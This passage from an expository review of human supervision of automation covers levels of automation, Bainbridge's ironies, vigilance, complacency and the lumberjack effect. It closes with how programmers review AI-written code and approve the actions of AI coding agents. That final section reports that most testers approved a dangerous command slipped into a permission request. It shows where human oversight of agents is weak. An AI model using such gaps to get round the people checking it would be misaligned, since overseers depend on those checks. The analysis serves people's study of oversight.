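| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few. |
| 4 | Suggests one. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person. |
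| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so. |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person. |

The most important change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person does nothing, whether because he is asleep, busy or undecided, the computer takes no action at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. The Patriot missile system makes this change when its crew switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

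The scale combines several different questions. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in whether the operator's silence counts as consent, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the computer tells the operator afterward. Moving from level 8 to 9, for example, doesn't change the computer's authority over the action. The numbers rank the arrangements, but they don't justify adding levels together or treating the steps as equal.

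### Four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages, because a single number cannot describe a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all. The stages are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high. The ten levels describe the decision stage.

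In SAGE, the air defense system of the 1950s, the computer displayed predicted interception points and an officer chose among them, which puts the choice of a weapon near level 2. The four stages describe SAGE more fully than this number, which on its own would make the system seem mostly manual.

| Stage | In SAGE | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Long-range radars reported automatically; people keyed in or punched onto cards the voice reports from ships and aircraft | High for radar, low for voice reports |
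| Analyzing information | The computer combined the returns into tracks and predicted where fighters could meet a target | High |
| Selecting an action | An officer chose which weapon to commit | Low |
| Carrying out the action | The computer sent steering instructions to some fighters by data link; for others, an operator read them over the radio | High with a data link, lower without |

If the Air Force had let the computer commit weapons unless an officer objected, only the third row would have changed, from about level 2 to level 6, but the officer's work would have changed far more than a reader would expect from that one cell.

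Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted the model to help designers choose how much to automate. A designer would propose a level of automation for each stage and consider how it might affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to stop checking, and skills. The designer would then consider how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. For risky decisions, they advised less automation at the decision stage than in gathering and analyzing information, partly because operators tend to take over badly when a highly automated system fails. The model gives designers an orderly set of questions, but they still have to estimate the answers for each system.

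### Letting the workload decide

All of these levels can be static, as SAGE's were. In 1979, Chu and Rouse proposed a rule by which a computer would take on more of the work when the person was busy. They treated a pilot as someone who flies the aircraft while serving a queue of other events that occasionally need his attention. A computer can handle those events too, but it steps in only when the number waiting reaches a threshold, which they set at one when the pilot was flying by hand and three when the autopilot was flying.

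An example with invented figures shows why the two thresholds differ. Suppose each event needs 15 seconds of undivided attention. With the autopilot on, a pilot can spare three quarters of his attention, so each event takes him 20 seconds. Flying by hand, he can spare only a quarter, so each takes 60. Clearing three waiting events with the autopilot on therefore takes a minute, as does clearing one when flying by hand, so both thresholds bring in the computer at about the same backlog, measured in time.

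Unlike the Fitts list, this rule does not allocate events by comparing how well the pilot and the computer handle them. The pilot might be better at every event and the computer should still take some of them, because leaving an event waiting too long can do more harm than having the computer handle it less well at once. One weakness of the rule is that responsibility keeps changing hands if the queue keeps crossing the threshold, and the pilot has to remember which events are his.

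The US Army wanted a similar switching point for real equipment. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA) in the AN/TSQ-73* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) describes tests made in 1975 on a prototype of Missile Minder, a command system that could assign incoming aircraft to missile batteries automatically, and faster than people could. The Army expected that an officer with enough time would make more intelligent assignments than the system, so it planned to let crews work by hand until they were overloaded and then switch to automatic operation.

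Three crews, each with an officer and two enlisted men, worked for six nights in the prototype's van against simulated raids of different sizes. One operator identified each aircraft as friendly or hostile, and another assigned a battery to each hostile one. Identification time rose by about two seconds for each additional aircraft in the attacking wave. Assignment time was already rising fast at eight aircraft, reached 176 seconds per aircraft at sixteen, and then fell to about 100 seconds in larger waves. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the operators had switched to a quicker but less careful way of choosing batteries. The share of identified aircraft that were assigned a battery dropped from about 70 percent in small and medium waves to about 49 percent in waves of 25 or more.

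A rule based only on the operators' speed would have missed this, since they sped up while the results got worse. Assignments took 92 seconds on average when the officer sat at the assignment console and entered his own decisions, against 131 when he stood behind the operators and told them what to do. Some of the apparent limit on human ability therefore came from a poor arrangement of the crew.

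The study could not show where the Army should switch to automatic operation, because it measured only people working by hand. Finding that point would have required running the automatic mode on the same raids and scoring the quality of its choices. These lightly trained crews began to struggle at eight aircraft, but the machine might have done better than the crews at four, or still worse than them at twelve. The plan also had crews monitor the automatic mode after the switch and override it if necessary, so they would have to check the fastest decisions in the largest raids just after failing to keep up themselves.

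### Objections to the scales

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels drew developers' attention to the machine and away from how the machine and its operator would work together. It also thought they gave the impression that a vehicle always works at one level, and that the levels are steps of increasing difficulty that developers should climb. SAGE worked at several levels at once, and a Patriot crew can change the system's level instantly by turning on its automatic mode.

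The four stages address part of this complaint because they let a designer describe a mixture of levels. Dynamic allocation addresses another part because the level can change during use. Neither addresses the objection that a scale of what the computer does leaves out how the person finds out what the computer is doing and corrects it.

David Kaber had helped to build such scales. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which he wrote with Mica Endsley, looked to intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved when the usual choice was to give a task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In 2018 he questioned the evidence for frameworks of this kind, arguing that they assume too much about how people process information and how one level differs from the next, and that they describe automation better than they predict its effects.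 Endsley replied in the same journal that the level of automation remains a central choice in any design. Someone has to decide whether the machine will suggest, ask or act, and designers need words for these options.

Both positions are reasonable, since a vocabulary can be useful to designers without being a theory of performance. Problems arise when a level is used in place of a measurement. Level 6 covers both a computer that gives its operator ten minutes to object and one that gives him ten seconds. Missile Minder's crews needed an average of 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a battery to it. If the automatic mode had waited ten seconds for a veto, an officer could have stopped an engagement, but he would not have had time to work out for himself whether he should.

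## Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants, doubted that anyone could do well at the job supervisory control leaves to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can increase rather than eliminate problems with human operators. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect.

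Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. She based her argument on other researchers' studies and her earlier work on what operators keep in mind. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as power generation, and took some examples from cockpits.

### The tasks the designer could not automate

Bainbridge began with designers who saw the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so tried to remove him. She thought designers' own mistakes could be a major source of operating problems, but she had no figures for this. People who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them, because staff may report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

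The operator also gets every task that the designer cannot think how to automate. Licklider had complained about this leftover allocation in 1960, and Bainbridge went further by working out what the leftover tasks demand of a person. For example, a designer might automate a plant's normal running and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. The operator would then control the process by hand only when it was changing or had gone wrong.

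Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, observe that she did not explicitly discuss the idea that Sarter, Woods and Billings later called the substitution myth. Her remark is still a good argument against that idea.

### What taking over requires

After automation, the operator mostly monitors the system and takes over when it fails, or calls somebody more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited several studies of operators who moved a process from one steady level to another, as when someone raises a vessel's temperature by ten degrees. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the process quickly and smoothly to its new level, while beginners made it swing above and below the target.

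She added that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner. He has to see the effect of each action before he takes the next one. If the process behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged. Yet he takes over only when something is wrong, when he should be more skilled and less busy than usual.

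The studies Bainbridge cited compared beginners with experienced operators. They did not follow the same operators through a long period of monitoring, so they show how a lack of skill hurts performance but not how fast skill fades.

Something close to what Bainbridge described happened years later on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. Strauch (2018), who helped investigate the case for the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes it in an article also called *Ironies of Automation*. The captain and the staff captain switched on an automatic navigation system and entered the wrong sea conditions. When alarms sounded, they raised the limit on how far the system could turn the ship. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The ship's turns grew sharper, and the second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched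 the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made each swing larger than the last until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Strauch chose cases that fit Bainbridge's argument, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

The operator also has to understand the plant well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge wrote that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She also thought people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom theory is a poor substitute. She mentioned a worry, without data, that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

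Finally, the operator needs a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge's earlier work suggested that operators remember their predictions and decisions, including what they intend to do next, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build up. She wrote that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm suddenly calls an operator into action, he doesn't have that time, and if he must act quickly he can use only minimal information. Bainbridge gave no source for the habit of arriving early, but if operators took it up themselves, it is telling evidence that they need the time.

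Operators gain manual skill, knowledge of the plant and a current picture of its state by controlling the process. Bainbridge called it a paradox that automation gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Having the operator only monitor and call a supervisor does not remove these difficulties, because the supervisor needs practice too and monitoring is itself hard. Citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments, as the 1951 group had, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible" and that alarms would have to do it. That is a strong conclusion to draw about control rooms from laboratory experiments. She also dismissed the traditional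 remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator might be unable to judge what he sees. In batch production, where variables have to follow a set course over time, he has to know the right values at each moment. A computer that makes decisions works faster than he does, considers more factors and applies its criteria more exactly, so he cannot check each decision as it happens. At best he can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgment should decide which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

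The word "impossible" fits some monitoring tasks better than others. Someone watching a controller that holds a tank at a fixed level only has to compare the reading with the target. When a computer compares thousands of ways to schedule forty jobs across several furnaces, the operator can see that two jobs clash, but he cannot tell whether a schedule without clashes is a good one.

Bainbridge also considered how operators feel about such work. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to operators partly because it assured them that they could take over. Without that skill, the job is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities it requires. She cited a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues that linked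 controllable processes with low stress and good health. The link held whether people or adequate automatic equipment controlled the process, so the study is not evidence against automation itself.

### Remedies and the difficulties they raise

If people cannot watch for rare faults, they need alarms to detect them, and they also need a warning when an alarm system fails. Bainbridge accepted that this might mean "alarms on alarms". She also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, as happened to the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some automatic analysis of the alarms would help, although the operator would then depend on that as well.

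Operators can also misinterpret an alarm. In 2010 a pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control center in Edmonton. The operators thought a gap had formed in the flow, which can happen where a pipeline rises and falls with the land, and they increased the pressure to close it. The supervisors they called in agreed. More than 17 hours passed before a company employee at the site told them about the rupture, which spilled over 800,000 gallons of oil. Strauch, who also worked on this investigation, connects the supervisors' mistake with Bainbridge's warning that supervisors need practice too.

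Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as with the leaking pressurizer. Strauch's example is a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The autopilot steered against the uneven thrust with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, and the aircraft fell into a steep spiral. The pilots recovered control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual changes in the process while still correcting them. Such reporting requires another automatic monitor, which can also fail.

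She also suggested that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow. The designer then gives up some of the speed and efficiency that justified automation. The operator may also gain little. In a study Ephrath described in 1980, performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

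For takeover, Bainbridge let the choice depend mainly on time.

| Situation | What she recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Stopping the process is simple and cheap | Shut it down automatically |
| Operators can leave the process for several minutes | Let them work out what is happening, then shut it down by hand |
| They have some time, but too little to think it through | Have them practice set responses often on a realistic simulator, and automate any actions they have no time for |
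| The process fails within seconds, without warning | Build a reliable automatic response whatever it costs; if nobody can, and a failure would cost too much, do not build the plant |

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their manual skill. She expected some readers to find this laughable and said they would have to provide simulators instead. Strauch shows that employers may not adopt either idea willingly. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

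Operators can learn the basic behavior of a process on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted trainers to teach general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

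Her last irony follows from the need for practice. In a plant with frequent alarms, operators practice diagnosis and control as part of their ordinary work, but they get less of this practice as the plant becomes more reliable. An operator who intervenes once a week practices about fifty times a year at no extra cost. If he intervenes only once in five years, his employer has to pay for nearly all of his practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on the damage a failed takeover would do, so a factory that can stop safely might reasonably skip training that an airline must provide.

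### Advice in place of control

Bainbridge also considered leaving the operator in control and having the computer help. She saw no point in a computer that tells an operator which button to press, since it could press the button itself. An operator who follows advice has more to do, but he reacts more slowly than if he had worked out the actions himself, and he gets no practice in thinking. She had doubts even about very good displays, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. An operator who takes in a display without effort may therefore learn little about the plant.

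The studies of computers that take over part of the load gave mixed results. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where there was more to do. This suggests that the computer should help when operators are busiest. But Sinaiko, who had worked on the Cornfield air defense tests, wrote in 1972 that operators let the computer make most of the assignments when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This is the opposite of what the Army assumed in its plan for Missile Minder.

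### Falling accident rates

The main reply to Bainbridge is that flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Boeing figures of more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures for commercial jets in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million. IATA also counts turboprops, but that could hardly explain so large a fall. Strauch writes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States around 1983. When he wrote, the country's two most recent fatal ones had been in 2009 and 2013.

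Single-year figures are less useful. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven the year before. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted four, down from ten, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*.

The long decline in accident rates is real, but it does not show how much automation contributed. Most of the fall in accidents per million flights came before 1970, well before the computerized cockpits of the 1980s. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the new technology in each generation of aircraft, although Airbus has an interest in saying so. Strauch also credits better procedures, oversight and training. A Boeing executive said in 2023 that accident rates had fallen 45 percent in twenty years and fatal accidents nearly 80 percent (FlightGlobal 2023). If both figures are rates, the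 share of accidents that killed anyone fell by nearly two thirds, so some of the gain may have come from milder or more survivable accidents.

Strauch also credits systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and aircraft on a collision course. These systems monitor the flight while a pilot or an autopilot flies the plane. Bainbridge's objections concern people who monitor machines, so gains from warning systems do little to refute her.

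Automation can reduce accidents overall while causing some of those that remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots flying by hand would have ten accidents in ten million flights. Automation prevents nine of them but adds two of the kind Bainbridge described, in which a pilot notices a fault too late or takes over badly. The total falls from ten to three. Going back to flying by hand would be a mistake, but the airline should still work on takeovers. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that automation does not remove the difficulties with operators, since she did not claim that it makes systems less safe overall.

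*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013, or fewer than one a year. In each, the pilots had serious trouble understanding and interacting with the automation. There is no matching count of the accidents that automation prevented, so nobody can calculate the net gain directly.

### What later reviewers found

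Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed cases from three fields that depend on technology. They found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They added a new irony from cloud computing, which is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Their cases came from published reports, so they could not determine how widespread the problems were.

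Strauch was struck by accidents that repeated the same error, in which crews stopped checking the airspeed because they thought the automatic throttle was controlling it. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots too fast after its throttle malfunctioned, and it ran off the runway. In 2009 a faulty throttle let a Boeing 737 slow from the selected 144 knots to 107 on its approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died. In the 2013 San Francisco crash, which killed three people, a pilot's action had made the throttle stop controlling speed, as designed. Airlines normally change training or procedures after an investigation, so the repetition suggests that knowing about the problem does not solve it. Strauch thinks people will demand human operators as long as developers cannot promise a fault-free system, and that the ironies will therefore persist.

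He also blames designers for adding more functions than operators can learn. A 2013 FAA review found that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights.

Endsley found progress on one of Bainbridge's problems. Two large reviews that pooled many experiments showed that people understand a situation better, and cope better with automation, when the system displays what it is doing and what it will do next. She thought Bainbridge's warnings about skills, workload and monitoring still held and also applied to AI. Some of the further ironies she described depend on the weaknesses of 2023 AI systems and will soon be out of date. Another becomes more serious as systems improve. A system that keeps learning can change without its operator noticing, so what the operator learned by practicing with it last year may now be wrong. Endsley therefore recommends refresher training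 as the system changes, in addition to the manual practice that Bainbridge wanted.

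## How well people monitor automation

Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's experiments when she called monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible". The Royal Air Force had asked Mackworth to study how well people watch a radar screen for long periods. His best-known results, published in 1948, support a weaker claim than hers.

### The clock test

Mackworth had military personnel watch a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. They also took longer to notice the jumps. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

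The steepest part of the decline therefore lasts roughly half an hour, though people still noticed signals after that. Noyes, in a short history of this work, adds that Mackworth's subjects did better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback on their performance, and, for a while, with amphetamines.

Watchers can miss more signals as time passes for two reasons. They may get worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or they may see as well as before but become less willing to report a doubtful signal because nearly every event so far has been ordinary. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. If both fall together, the watcher has probably become more cautious. If hits fall and false alarms don't, the watcher has become worse at seeing the difference. Rest might help a watcher whose eyes are tired,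 while one who has become cautious may need reminding that signals do occur.

Later researchers found the vigilance decrement in tasks modeled on cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control. But these experiments need signals frequent enough to measure a detection rate within a session. They can't reproduce the situation of a reactor operator, who may wait years for a particular fault. Bainbridge may be closer to right about such rare faults than the clock test shows, but the test can't be used as evidence for that.

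### Complacency and automation bias

Operators usually have other things to do while they monitor. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several tasks at once. They did some by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

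When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the machine's reliability was constant or varied. When they also had other work to do, those whose machine had constant reliability seem to have stopped checking it often enough, while those whose machine varied in reliability kept checking.

Parasuraman and colleagues described this as *complacency*, which means checking an automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants. Identifying complacency requires a benchmark for how much checking is warranted, because checking takes time from other work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes five seconds and an undetected failure loses ten minutes of work. Checking every time is then worthwhile only if the machine fails more often than once in 120 cases. An operator who rarely checks is using time sensibly if the machine fails once in ten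 thousand cases, but is complacent if it fails once in ten. The number of missed failures alone is not enough to distinguish these two situations.

In a 1996 follow-up, operators took manual control for a time between periods of automation, and afterwards they were again better at detecting failures. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in every shift to maintain skill. The follow-up suggests that this would also help operators monitor the automation, though the study lasted hours at most, far shorter than the years a shift system runs.

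*Automation bias* is a related problem, in which a person follows a machine's advice, or takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. Researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a surgeon may operate with a navigation system that shows where an instrument is in the body. If the display is off by a few millimeters and he cuts where it points although the tissue in front of him looks wrong, he commits an error of commission. Checking more often, which would reduce complacency, would not necessarily cure automation bias, because the bias affects what people believe once they have looked.

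### Taking over after a failure

Operators who detect a failure may still take over slowly or poorly, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a navigation task in which people made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had been working without it. They also had poorer *situation awareness*, meaning their knowledge of what was going on and what it implied. This loss of awareness was smaller when people had kept part of the decision-making. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had gone from working things out to looking on.

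In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared two or more degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people performed, and calculated how far the two orders agreed using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. With three conditions there are three pairs. If performance improves with automation in all three, tau is +1, and if it improves in two and worsens in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. If the orders are exactly opposite, tau is −1.

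| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but performance after a failure got worse. Researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The evidence for better routine performance is much stronger than that for worse performance after a failure. Five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure found that it got worse with more automation, and the results on workload and awareness were close to the threshold for statistical significance.

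The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments whose conditions ranged from automation that only analyzed information to automation that also chose the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after failure. This fits the advice Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave in 2000 to automate decisions less than analysis when mistakes are serious. A plausible explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation and so remember it. But to judge from the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and members of the same Berlin group ran both, so the −0.90 result needs repeating elsewhere.

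More automation can be worthwhile even if it makes operators worse at handling failures. Suppose that routine errors cost a plant $200 a day with a modest system and $100 with a highly automated one. A failure costs $10,000 with the modest system but $30,000 with the highly automated one, because the operator takes over badly. The extra automation saves $100 a day and adds $20,000 to each failure, so it pays as long as failures come less than once in 200 days. Improving the machine's reliability strengthens the case for automation, unless operators then check so little that each remaining failure costs more.

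### Students and licensed crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts in a realistic simulation. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks would hold for professional crews. In their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they re-examined four simulator studies run between 1998 and 2009.

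In the 2009 study, an automatic system brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers searched the results, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators had kept track of it. After process experts reviewed the 17 probable cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance had not occurred.

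The 1998 study sorted realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting what the automatic devices and the operators each did, but they could get almost any classification by changing the formula. In the first of two experiments from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failure, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves acknowledged as weaknesses that most participants were engineers who worked alone, and that nobody had to use the automated procedures.

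*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports the other 2002 experiment at length. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automated help in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the pooled laboratory studies predicted. Workload and performance after failure did not change in the predicted way.

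Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They argued that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect because the failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the system guiding crews through the procedure kept working correctly. More help from a working system should, if anything, make a broken valve easier to deal with. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators how important various readings were, which an operator can know without knowing the readings. They did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. And with eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

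The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the pooled experiments concern people who lose a machine they have relied on, and these crews never lost theirs. Wickens and colleagues also point to the operators' own ratings, which did show out-of-the-loop difficulties increasing with automation, as expected. People can misjudge their own performance, but these ratings at least come from professionals.

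Jamieson and Skraaning are more convincing about the limits of the laboratory evidence. Replying to Kaber, who had himself criticized scales of automation, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce from one how people will perform in the other. Professionals have years of practice and colleagues who check their work, while a student in a laboratory may have had an hour's training and has nothing at stake. Students may be a fair substitute for some purposes. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission test facility, concludes that they can help to identify safety concerns related to workload, but this does not establish how experts take over from a failed machine.

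The few studies with professionals have mixed results even for routine performance. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation, air traffic controllers showed no difference, and in one study military personnel who were new to the task did worse. Findings are also mixed in driving, where almost everyone is an experienced operator. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of workload when the car did part of the driving, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. Control room designers should treat the trade-off as a real possibility and test for it with crews by making the automation itself fail.

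### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers have recently become monitors on a large scale. AI systems write much of the code at some companies, and people are supposed to check it. At most software companies, a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who sat for two hours with almost nothing to do, these reviewers have more to read than they can manage.

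In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

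| Share of pull requests that received ... | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| a review with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The change is larger than these percentages suggest because the number of pull requests also grew. There were 310 at the end for every 100 at the start. If the percentages cover the same period, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while his approvals without comment roughly doubled.

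The 1993 experiment is closer to reviewing AI-written code than the clock test is. People who only had to monitor did it well, but people who also had other work did it poorly. It is less clear whether the reviewers were complacent, because that depends on how often the code was wrong. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been sparing its reviewers useless work or letting problems build up, and these figures do not show which.

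Approvals without comment are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves without reading. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI drew about 9 percent more comments from people and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. Reviewers who engaged with AI-written code took it seriously. The company they studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools and adopted them early, so other companies may see a smaller rise in volume, or handle it worse.

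*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites similar findings from a broader sample, which the vendor Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, while time spent in review rose 91 percent and bugs rose 9 percent. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

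### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission for each action by default. Asking permission is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts only if the person approves.

Many users move away from approving each step as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

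That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures only partly support it. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. The users with 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay, and data on interruptions doesn't include the problems people overlooked.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the experiment. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about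 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent resembles Mackworth's, although it compares different people rather than the same people over time. The overall rate is much lower than any in the clock test. One reason may be that the testers wanted to get on with the programming and each request interrupted them, so they weren't looking for dangerous commands the way Mackworth's men were looking for double steps. Another may be that the code wasn't theirs, so a mistake would not have hurt them. Developers protecting their own work may do better, but we don't know by how much.

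In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of these requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which is more telling. Plans are far fewer and give people something to judge, though they may also just need changing more often than commands do. Still, the contrast fits what the laboratory studies suggest about keeping people involved in choosing the action.

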